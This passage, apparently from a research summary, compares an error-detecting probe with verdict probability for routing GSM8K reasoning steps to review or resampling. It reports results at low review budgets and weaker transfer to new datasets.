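where the average covers every possible review budget from 0 to 100%. An operator uses only one budget, and two signals with the same AUROC can differ there. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the AUROC values were too close to establish a difference, but the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% budget. A router that can afford to escalate only a few steps should therefore compare signals at the rate it intends to use.

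Catching more errors didn't always improve routing. In another test on GSM8K, the system selected 10% of questions to answer several more times and took the majority answer. Selecting questions with the probe worked better than chance for both models, but it beat the verdict probability only for the model that was worse at judging. Presumably, further attempts couldn't fix some of the errors the probe found.

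The probe also had a lower AUROC on a new dataset than a probe trained on that dataset, for every model and for transfer in both directions. Gulati and Wunder changed the models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length along with the dataset, so the unfamiliar questions may not be the only cause. An operator who changes any of the three would need to retest the probe on labelled answers.
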